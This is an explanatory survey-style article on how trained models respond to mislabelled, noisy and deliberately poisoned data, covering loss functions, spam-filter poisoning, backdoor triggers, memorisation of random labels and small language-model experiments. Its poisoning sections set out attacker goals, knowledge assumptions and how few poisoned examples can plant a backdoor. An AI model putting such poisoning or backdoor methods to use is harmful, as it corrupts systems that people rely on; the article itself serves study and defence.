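# How learned models handle inconsistent or poisoned training examples

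## What are inconsistent and poisoned training examples?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training examples. Any large training set contains some inconsistent examples, whose label or content conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". Most are probably accidents, but some result from data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or changing training examples to alter the trained model. Researchers have studied data poisoning since the mid-2000s, first in spam filters and other security software, and later in image classifiers and language models.

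### How each example pulls on the model

In supervised learning, the setting of most of this research, every example pairs an input with a label: an email with the word "spam", say, or an image with the name of the object in it. The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, which determine what it predicts for each input. A loss function scores how far a prediction is from the label. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

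average loss = (1/n) × [loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n]

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters in small steps that lower the average loss over the training examples. The gradient of this average is the average of the examples' gradients, so each example pushes the parameters towards values that fit it better. An example with a wrong label does this in the same way as one with a correct label, because the formula doesn't account for whether labels are correct. A language model's initial training on a large body of text works the same way, with the next word in place of the label.

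Suppose that the same question occurs four times in the training set, three times with the answer A and once with the answer B. The model gives A the probability p and B the probability 1 − p. The usual loss here is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. The average loss is then

−¾ ln p − ¼ ln(1 − p)

and it is smallest where 3/p = 1/(1 − p), at p = 0.75. More confidence in A makes the average worse. At p = 0.99 the loss is about 1.16, against 0.56 at the optimum, because the single B example now costs 4.6 by itself.

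This is called frequency matching. The model gives each answer the probability with which it occurred in training, whether or not it is correct. Even if B were true and A a common misconception, the best prediction would still be 75% A. A system that always picks the most likely answer will reply A every time, so users won't see the contradiction. A system that samples from the probabilities will reply B about a quarter of the time.

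The choice of loss matters more when the examples contain numbers in place of answers. Suppose a model must give a single number for four examples with the values 1, 1, 1 and 5. Average squared loss, where the loss is (prediction − value)², is smallest at the mean, which is 2, a value that no example contains. Average absolute loss, where the loss is the distance between prediction and value, is smallest at the median, which is 1, so here the odd example has no effect. If the 5 becomes 101, the squared-loss answer moves to 26 while the absolute-loss answer stays at 1. Squared loss gives an example more pull the further it lies from the prediction, whereas absolute loss gives it the same pull at any distance, so the three examples at 1 outweigh the other one.

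Both calculations assume that the inputs are identical, so the model has to compromise between their labels. Real inputs nearly always differ in some way, and a large network can use the difference to fit an inconsistent example individually, which is how networks can memorise even random labels. All inputs also share the same parameters, so an update from one example can change predictions on others.

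### Noise, systematic mistakes and poisoning

Label noise means wrong labels that arise without an attacker. It occurs when annotators make mistakes, instructions are ambiguous, or automatic labelling programs assign the wrong label. How much harm it does depends on whether the errors have a pattern. Random errors are wrong answers that the model cannot predict from the question, such as scattered typing mistakes in a table of sums. Coherent errors all follow from one false rule, such as never carrying the one when working out the sums.

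Wrong answers affect a model more when they agree. Suppose a quarter of the recorded answers to a question are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over fifty wrong answers, each gets 0.5% of the probability, far less than the right answer. If the errors all agree, one wrong answer gets 25%. A false rule also carries over to new questions, whereas scattered errors contain no pattern that could.

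Poisoning differs from both in that someone chooses the examples for their effect. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes only the labels. In clean-label poisoning, a human would call every inserted example's label correct, and the harm comes from the example's content, which the attacker may have altered too slightly for anyone to notice. A poisoned example therefore need not look inconsistent. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, reports that flipping the best-chosen labels can do far more damage than flipping the same number at random, although finding the best set is computationally intractable and attackers have to approximate it.

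Intent can be hard to infer from the data. Cinà and colleagues count Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning in practice. Tay was meant to learn language from its users and picked up offensive statements from them. The training procedure would have treated the same messages the same way if nobody had meant harm.

Text planted for a model to retrieve at the time of use is a different problem, because it involves no training.

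### What an attacker may want

Three aims recur in the literature, and a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs can illustrate all of them.

The attacker may want to degrade the model generally, so that it misreads many ordinary signs. This aim is theoretically interesting because it takes a large change to the model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) asks how someone who controls 1% of the training data could add 10% to the test error. General degradation is also the easiest aim to notice. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe that routine performance monitoring will usually reveal such an attack, though often later than the model's owner would like.

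A second attacker may want the model to misread the stop sign at one particular crossing but still read all the others correctly. Standard tests are unlikely to include that sign.

The remaining aim of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The poisoned examples pair the trigger with the label that the attacker wants, so the model learns to associate the two. Any input that contains the trigger then gets that label, including inputs that did not exist at the time of training. The attacker must also be able to get the trigger into the input when the model is in use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and test data.

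### What an attacker may know and control

Researchers have to state what they assume about the attacker, because their results mean little otherwise. Most commonly, they assume the attacker can supply or alter part of the data and the victim does the training. Sometimes they assume the attacker also controls the labels, which is often unrealistic. Anybody can submit a file to a malware-collection service, for example, but antivirus software determines whether it is labeled malicious. At the other extreme, the victim outsources all the training to a firm that turns out to be hostile. Cinà and colleagues point out that raising the error rate would be futile in that case, because the victim can test the finished model before accepting it, although a backdoor could pass the test.

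A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the settings of the training run. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do lets researchers judge a defence against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, gives the example of recommender systems, where an attacker can manipulate the record of users' choices without access to the algorithm that learns from it. Many cases fall in between, such as an attacker who has a copy of a model after pretraining (a first training on a very large corpus) but hasn't seen the smaller, chosen set that a company will use to fine-tune it.

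Papers don't always use the same name for the same kind of attack. An attacker with partial knowledge can train a stand-in model on similar data, design the poison against it, and rely on the poison also working against the real model. Cinà and colleagues call this a black-box attack, while Vassilev and colleagues treat it as the typical grey-box method. When two papers both claim success in a "black-box" setting, it is worth checking what each attacker knew or had access to.

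Attackers also differ in whether they know the test data. An attack on one particular input requires knowing that input. For attacks meant to degrade a model's overall performance, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes attackers who know everything, including the test set, from attackers who have only the training data. It considers the second assumption more feasible because companies often keep their test data private, and it found that existing attacks using only the training data were weak and often failed against deep neural networks.

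### How researchers measure the effect

Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves correctly on ordinary inputs. Attack success rate is how often it does what the attacker wanted on the inputs the attacker targeted. An attacker who wants general degradation measures success by the fall in clean accuracy. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants both figures to be high, because the owner has no reason to inspect a model that works well on all other inputs.

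The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. With m poisoned examples among n clean ones, it equals m/(n + m). It is easy to confuse with m, the absolute number of poisoned examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face-recognition models, assuming that the attacker knew neither the model nor its training data. About 50 images, added to a training set of some 600,000, gave an attack success rate above 90%. That is a poisoning rate of roughly 0.008%, whereas earlier work had often assumed about 20%. The percentage alone might make the attack seem nearly impossible, even though 50 images seem easy to supply. The distinction matters even more for language models, because the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant in experiments across very different model and dataset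 sizes.

### From spam filters to the first poisoning studies

The early work was on email spam filters. A Bayesian spam filter scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the words in a new message. Many filters kept learning from incoming mail, so spammers could in principle add examples to the training set by sending messages.

At a 2004 conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on a spam filter that used word statistics. The first added random words to a spam message, but only 0.04% of the altered messages were delivered. The second found a few words that helped spam get through, but it required sending 10,000 messages to a single user and getting feedback on which ones arrived. Both attacks tried to get spam past the filter without changing the filter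 itself. Graham-Cumming's later review, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), distinguished this from attempts to corrupt the filter's word statistics so that it rejects legitimate mail, which is poisoning in the sense used here.

*A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) describes an experiment of that second sort, which took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages and added common English words to the spam. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, which means it rejected roughly 235 legitimate messages instead of 87. A version of the filter that ignored uninformative words did better but still fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. Both poisoned filters nevertheless caught every spam message. Stern and colleagues did not think the danger was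 immediate, because filters already trained on clean mail would change slowly and the major spammers would all have to cooperate, even though any one of them could get more mail through by leaving the poisoning to the others.

Graham-Cumming was similarly unimpressed in 2006. He diluted a filter's statistics with 341,700 extra messages, which let 101 of 3,417 spam messages through, and concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or defeatable.

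NIST's taxonomy dates the first known poisoning attack to that same year, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, although the experiment by Stern and colleagues is two years older. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the case for taking spam-filter poisoning seriously. Their paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attack messages contained many words that also occur in legitimate mail, and the victim correctly labeled every attack message as spam.

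Before smoothing, the filter scores a word by dividing the share of spam messages that contain it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose the filter has seen 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appeared in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. After the filter sees 100 more spam messages that contain the word, the score rises to 0.67, and the word now counts against any message that uses it.

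With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000 (about 1%), the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. A narrower attack aimed to block one expected email. When the attacker guessed 30% of the email's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets, though there were only 20 targets. The 1% figure understates how much of the training text was poisoned, because the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues report that when attack messages made up 2% of the messages, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. Counted in words, the poisoning rate was about 86%.

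Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed that a single poisoned example can substantially raise a classifier's error. They used a simple classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and trained it on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, such as 7 from 1. To make the poisoned example, they flipped the label of an ordinary image and altered the image step by step, each time in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss on a separate set of images. In the runs they showed, adding this one image to the training set raised error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%, well above the error from flipping the label alone. The results varied widely between samples, and the attacker knew the whole training set, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. They suggested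 that a real attacker could use a substitute set drawn from the same source.

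## Do models memorise examples that contradict the rest of their data?

A simple classifier, like the one that Biggio and colleagues poisoned with a single image, can often fit a bad example only by getting some good ones wrong. A large neural network can usually memorise the bad example and keep the general pattern for other inputs. Experiments since 2016 have shown that networks do this readily, although how much accuracy they lose on other inputs varies a great deal.

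### Networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with one drawn at random. The new labels had no connection to the images, so a network could only get them right by memorising them. A small version of Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training images. It scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing gives with ten classes. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it scored 85.75% on new images.

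Training on random labels took only somewhat longer, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to stall or at least slow down a lot. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so about 103,000 parameters would be enough for that dataset, a sixteenth of what their Inception network had.

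These results undermined the common view that large networks do well on new data because something, usually thought to be regularisation, stops them from memorising. Regularisation methods discourage complicated fits. Weight decay, for example, keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with its regularisers on. With true labels, switching off weight decay and random cropping of the images lowered the Inception network's CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

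Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90% that guessing gives. The share of random labels in such experiments is larger than the share of wrong ones, because a random label is sometimes right. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that randomising a share p of the labels among K classes changes only p − p/K of them. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, randomising half the labels makes 45% of all labels wrong.

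Networks that can memorise everything don't necessarily do so on real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained 100 networks from different random starting points for a single pass through the data, then checked which of 1,000 examples each one misclassified. On real data, the networks classified many examples correctly nearly every time and misclassified others nearly every time. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. All examples should be about equally hard for a learner that stores them one by one, so the networks were evidently using patterns that many real examples share.

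Arpit and colleagues corrupted between 20% and 80% of the examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they randomised labels, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as the networks fitted the noise. Dropout, a regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slowed the memorising of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

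### Why random errors can cancel

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that networks can often classify new images accurately after training on mostly wrong labels, even if they are able to memorise those labels. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still classified over 90% of new MNIST digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was above 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, the true class was among the network's five best guesses over 70% of the time.

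Counting the labels helps explain the MNIST result. Out of 100 random labels over ten digits, about ten are right by chance. Adding the one correct label gives the correct digit about 11 of every 101 labels, while each wrong digit gets about 10. A model that matches these frequencies assigns the correct digit a probability of 10.9% and every other digit 9.9%, so it will be right if it always picks the most likely digit.

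Training can find this small difference because of how the errors add up. With cross-entropy loss, an example pushes the score for each class up or down in proportion to y − p, where p is the model's probability for the class, and y is 1 if the label names that class and 0 otherwise. Averaged over random labels for ten classes, y is 0.1, so the random labels together push every class towards a probability of 10%. This makes the model less confident without favouring any particular wrong answer, while the correct labels all favour the right one. The same happens across similar images, since they affect the parameters in similar ways. In line with this, randomly labelled images from a different collection reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did, and random pixels hardly reduced it.

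The cancellation is only approximate at each step, because training normally averages over a small batch of examples. Rolnick and colleagues used batches of 128, so with 100 random labels per correct one, a batch contained only one or two labels that were guaranteed correct. Larger batches made the networks more tolerant of noise, as this explanation predicts.

There must also be enough correct data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. This helps explain the steady decline that Zhang and colleagues saw. In their experiment each wrong label replaced a correct one, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones.

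In Rolnick and colleagues' main experiments, the same image appeared many times with different labels. No network can fit all of those labels at once, so memorising was partly ruled out from the start. They repeated the test with a different image for every random label and found essentially no difference. But the repeat used 2,500 correct examples from the 60,000 in MNIST, which left at most 23 noisy images for each, so it did not test the most extreme ratios.

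Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, when errors fall evenly on all the wrong classes, certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow without limit, provided that the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K for K classes. With ten classes the limit is 90%, just above the level in the noisiest MNIST experiment, where 90 in every 101 labels were wrong. With two classes the limit is only 50%, because all the errors fall on the same wrong answer.

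Models tolerate wrong labels most easily when the errors are spread evenly. When Rolnick and colleagues skewed the wrong labels towards particular digits, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. They didn't test coherent errors, which follow from one false rule, and they assumed nobody had chosen the errors to do damage.

### Common patterns first, exceptions later

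The timing that Arpit and colleagues noticed is clearest on the mislabelled images. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, though it had only received the wrong label for them. Later it switched to predicting the wrong labels.

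A model can learn the majority label first and memorise the exceptions later because each label's pull weakens as the model's prediction approaches it. Suppose that, of 100 photographs of dogs, 60 are labelled "dog" and 40 "cat". At first the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 on all of them. The correct labels pull towards "dog" with a total strength of 60 × 0.5 = 30 and the wrong ones pull towards "cat" with 40 × 0.5 = 20, so the model moves towards "dog". If it later gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 on the correctly labelled photographs and 0.6 on the others, the correct labels pull with only 60 × 0.05 = 3, but the wrong ones pull with 40 × 0.6 = 24. Because the photographs differ in detail, the network can use those details to change its answer on the mislabelled ones alone.

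Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier separating two clouds of points also fits the exceptions later than the other examples, if the points have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. This sequence therefore doesn't require a deep network. Because of the delay, one can stop training before the model fits the exceptions. Filters that discard examples with a high loss depend on the same delay.

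Networks also forget examples that they have already learned. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a forgetting event as a change from classifying a training example correctly to misclassifying it. In MNIST, 91.7% of the examples were never forgotten after being learned, in any of five training runs, compared with 31.3% in CIFAR-10, which is harder. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the network forgot the mislabelled images most often, and every one of them was forgotten at least once or never learned. The same images were forgotten much less with their original labels, so the wrong labels caused the extra forgetting. A plausible reason is that the network has to fit each wrong label individually, without support from the rest of the data, so updates from other examples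 can easily undo what it learned. Chemists have since used forgetting events to clean reaction data.

Recent work suggests that models don't always learn common patterns first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, found that small networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the start of training, both on arithmetic problems and on MNIST. They used full-batch training, where every step averages over the entire training set, and suggest that mislabelled examples can produce larger individual gradients in this setting. This can't be the full explanation, because the proof for linear models by Liu and colleagues also assumes full-batch training, and there correct labels are fitted first. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), another study of simple networks, also found that correct labels were fitted first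 in every model it tested. That still seems to be the usual order in ordinary training.

### When fitting the noise does harm

Benign overfitting means that a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts new cases almost as well as possible. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in a linear model, which predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding the results. If there are more weights than examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the standard choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares.

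Suppose each input has 10,000 unimportant features, each randomly +1 or −1, and one training value is too high by 1. The smallest change to the weights that fits this error alters each weight by 1/10,000. On the faulty example, these changes add up to 1. On a new input, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.01. With only four features, the typical effect on a new input would be 0.5. A model with many unimportant features can therefore fit an error with little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

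With many noisy examples, the effects accumulate. For n examples with d random, normally distributed features and noise of variance 1, a standard calculation gives the average squared error that the fitted noise adds to new predictions. It is n/(d − n − 1) when there are clearly more features than examples, and d/(n − d − 1) for an ordinary least-squares fit when there are clearly fewer. With 100 examples the results are:

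| Number of features | Squared error added by the noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

The damage is worst where the model has just enough freedom to fit every example, because it then needs large weights to do so. This agrees with the condition Bartlett and colleagues found, that the unimportant directions must greatly outnumber the examples. The model must also learn the real pattern, which the table doesn't cover. It can do that if the pattern lies in a few strong features and the weak ones absorb the noise.

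Neural networks show a similar peak, in a pattern called double descent. As the network grows, its error on new data falls, rises around the interpolation threshold, where it can only just fit all the training labels, and then falls again. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% and 20% added label noise. More noise raised the peak and moved it towards larger networks, which makes sense because fitting more exceptions takes more capacity. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that small networks fitted mostly the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones, while the largest networks fitted both and their outputs changed more smoothly around each training point. It also found a peak on the standard labels of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so added noise isn't necessary for a peak.

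Newer experiments have also found this effect. Liu and Lu saw it with several training methods, and found that stronger weight decay moved the peak to larger networks. Error can also rise and fall again as training continues, but in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* this happened in only one of the networks, after that network had fitted both the correct and the wrong labels.

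Benign overfitting happens only under certain conditions. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, showed that it generally fails in linear regression when the true relationship isn't linear. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that it can also depend on whether the data follow a normal distribution and on how one measures the size of the weights. For practical networks, *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) proposes a middle category, tempered overfitting, in which fitting the noise makes predictions worse but not useless. The steady decline in the partly randomised CIFAR-10 experiments fits this category better than benign overfitting.

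### Rare examples can look like mistakes

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why ignoring every example that disagrees with the rest can make a model less accurate. Feldman counts an example's label as memorised if the model predicts it after training on the full dataset but probably wouldn't if that example were left out. Many real datasets have a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of example that together make up a substantial part of the data. A model may have to memorise the only example of a rare kind to recognise the next one.

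Suppose 10% of all bird photographs show one of 1,000 rare species, each of which accounts for one photograph in 10,000. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, about 368 of these species will appear exactly once. A learner that treats every isolated example as a mistake will get those species wrong, which lowers its accuracy on new photographs by about 3.7 percentage points. If it memorises the single photograph of a species instead, it has a good chance of recognising that species again.

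Now suppose the training set also contains 100 isolated wrong labels. The learner has 468 odd examples and cannot tell from the data which are mislabelled. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable during training. Fitting all 468 is probably worthwhile, since most are correct and a wrong label mainly affects predictions on very similar inputs. With 1,000 wrong labels, fitting every odd example might not be worthwhile. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising can do harm when the noise rate is high, and says it is unclear how well some of the theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

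The forgetting experiments offer some practical support for Feldman's view. Among correctly labelled images, the ones that networks forgot most were unusual or hard to make out. Toneva and colleagues removed a large share of the least-forgotten images from CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, whereas removing images at random quickly reduced it. The often-forgotten images apparently contained information that the typical ones didn't. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also combine features memorised from different rare examples to handle new combinations.

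### A rule and its exceptions in one network

It is easier to tell whether a network has learned a rule or is only relying on resemblances between examples when it is trained on arithmetic rather than photographs. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 97, where the count starts again at 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 gives 13. In a typical experiment, the network trained on half of the 9,409 possible sums, with random answers replacing the correct ones in 35% of that half, or about 1,650 sums.

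Without regularisation, a two-layer network fitted nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and also got nearly 100% of the unseen sums right. It had learned the rule together with its exceptions. Doshi and colleagues could look for the two inside the network because one of them, Andrey Gromov, had already published a mathematical solution to the problem. In that solution, the score for a candidate answer q to the sum m + n is an average of cosines:

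score(q) = average over frequencies k of cos(2πk(m + n − q)/97)

If q is the right answer, every cosine equals 1 and the score is high, whereas for any other q the cosines largely cancel. Neurons that take part in this calculation have weights that form a regular wave, so one can measure how wave-like each neuron is. The neurons fell into two groups. Removing the least wave-like neurons first lowered accuracy on the corrupted sums and left accuracy on the rest almost unchanged. Removing the most wave-like neurons first destroyed accuracy on new sums, but the network still reproduced the wrong training answers.

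With enough weight decay, a form of regularisation, the network gave the true answers even to the sums whose training answers were wrong. It therefore matched only about 65% of the training answers but got 100% of new sums right. It had first fitted all the training answers and then stopped reproducing the wrong ones, the reverse of the order that Liu and colleagues saw in CIFAR-10. Even stronger weight decay also stopped the network from applying the rule. With too few examples or too many errors, it memorised the training answers and did no better than chance on new sums.

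Liu and Lu tested a higher proportion of wrong answers, using addition modulo 113. A network trained with 80% wrong answers predicted new sums poorly, but its accuracy became nearly perfect when they kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights. The network had learned the rule, but the memorised errors had interfered with its predictions. The errors were spread over 112 wrong answers, so the correct answer to any kind of sum was still by far the most common. Assigning each neuron to either the rule or the exceptions worked less well than filtering the waves, so the clean separation that Doshi and colleagues found may be special to their simpler networks.

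### Evidence from language models

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied the same questions in small language models trained from scratch. One model learned four-digit addition from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had wrong answers. After 4,000 training steps, it predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, showing the same early learning as image networks. After about 5,000 steps, it began to switch to the wrong digits. By the end of training, it had memorised the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly.

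The correct answer remained detectable inside the model even after it had memorised a wrong one. Du and colleagues applied the model's final output step to its earlier layers to see which digit each would produce. In the third of four layers, about half of the mislabelled sums gave the correct digit and about 10% gave the memorised one. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. A second model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require finding the mentor first. Removing the information about the mentor from the model's intermediate state also made the memorised wrong answers less likely. The model seems to have built its exceptions on top of the normal calculation, whereas the modular arithmetic networks used separate neurons for them. These were small models trained with at most 10% noise, and Du and colleagues expect accuracy on new questions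 to collapse eventually as noise increases.

Fine-tuning of pretrained models gives a more mixed picture. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2, with 124 million, 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. For reviews, the experiment swapped positive and negative labels. For questions about a passage and for translation into French, it replaced the correct output with an unrelated one from the same dataset. Higher scores are better in every row:

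| Task (measure) | Model | No added noise | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.33 | 90.72 | 88.82 | 75.51 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.41 | 90.71 | 81.62 | 57.72 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.12 | 91.62 | 95.12 | 85.13 |
| Question answering (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.51 | 33.68 | 32.64 | 31.58 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.00 | 60.91 | 51.90 | 49.72 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.72 | 79.00 | 52.20 | 73.93 |
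| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.08 | 3.79 | 2.47 | 1.84 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.80 | 43.52 | 42.44 | 42.68 |
| | Llama-2 | 51.95 | 51.86 | 49.95 | 50.37 |

The translation results for the two larger models fit the idea that unrelated errors cancel. With 40% of the reference translations wrong, Qwen2 and Llama-2 lost only about two points. Each sentiment example has only one possible wrong answer, so the errors are consistent with one another. With 40% of the sentiment answers wrong, close to the theoretical limit of 50% for two classes, the models lost between 9 and 37 points. The question answering results fit less well, because unrelated wrong answers considerably lowered the scores of Qwen2 and Llama-2. Llama-2 also scored much better on question answering with 40% wrong answers than with 30%. Extra errors are unlikely to have helped, so chance differences between training runs probably affect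 some of these figures.

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers added artificial errors at random. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study in which Zhu and colleagues found that BERT, an earlier language model, tolerated artificial label noise but did substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on each example's content.

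## Which system does a model learn when its data contain two that conflict?

Random errors largely cancel out, but errors can also follow a consistent pattern. If thousands of worked examples use the same faulty method, the training data contain two systems that give different answers to the same questions, and a model could learn either or both. Frequency matching predicts that the model will give each system a probability equal to its share of the data. Models often come close to this, but the result also depends on whether they can predict the errors, how simple each system is, and what kind of text the claims appear in.

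### The same problem solved correctly and wrongly

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The problems covered multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Since correct and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, neither frequency nor style could favour the correct ones.

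One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and arrives at 2x + 15. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors that varied from problem to problem, such as 2x + 11 in the last step of this one. In another version, the errors were coherent, with one false rule for each type of problem. For brackets, the rule was to multiply only the first term, which gives 6x + 5 − 4x = 2x + 5.

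The main models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters. Later experiments used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

### How to measure a preference

Comparing the probability a model gives the correct solution with the probability it gives a wrong one is a misleading test if the wrong answer can take several forms. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions are wrong but can't predict which of N wrong answers will appear. If it matches frequencies, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N. With 12 possible wrong answers, about the average in this experiment, each gets 0.042. The correct answer is then twelve times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the wrong answers together have half the probability.

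Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong 1) + P(wrong 2) + … + P(wrong N)]

In the example, this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 12 × 0.042), or 50%. A model that has memorised the wrong answer in its training data also scores 50%, because it assigns that answer a probability of 0.5 and the other eleven zero. A share of 50% therefore means no preference, however many wrong answers are possible.

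The results for the main models, averaged over four training runs, were:

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all wrong answers | Random errors: share against the one in the data | Random errors: how often the correct answer beats the one in the data | One coherent rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
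| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model had a modest but real preference for the correct answer over random errors, nine points above the 50% expected with no preference. The two comparisons that use a single wrong answer overstate this preference by a factor of three or four. In the smaller models, those comparisons appear to show a strong preference, but the full measure shows none.

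Small models give some probability even to wrong answers they never saw, so the low shares in the first column don't mean that these models prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained models on arithmetic without any false rule, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The measure could therefore miss a weak preference in the smallest models. On a second set of problems, where each text gave only one solution, the advantage over random errors appeared at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and was 59.4% at 86 million.

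A coherent rule gives only one wrong answer, so the choice of measure makes no difference. The shares are slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were on average about half a character shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When the two solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. On the second set of problems, the share at 86 million parameters was 50.1%. The models evidently had no general tendency to favour correct mathematics over a consistent false rule.

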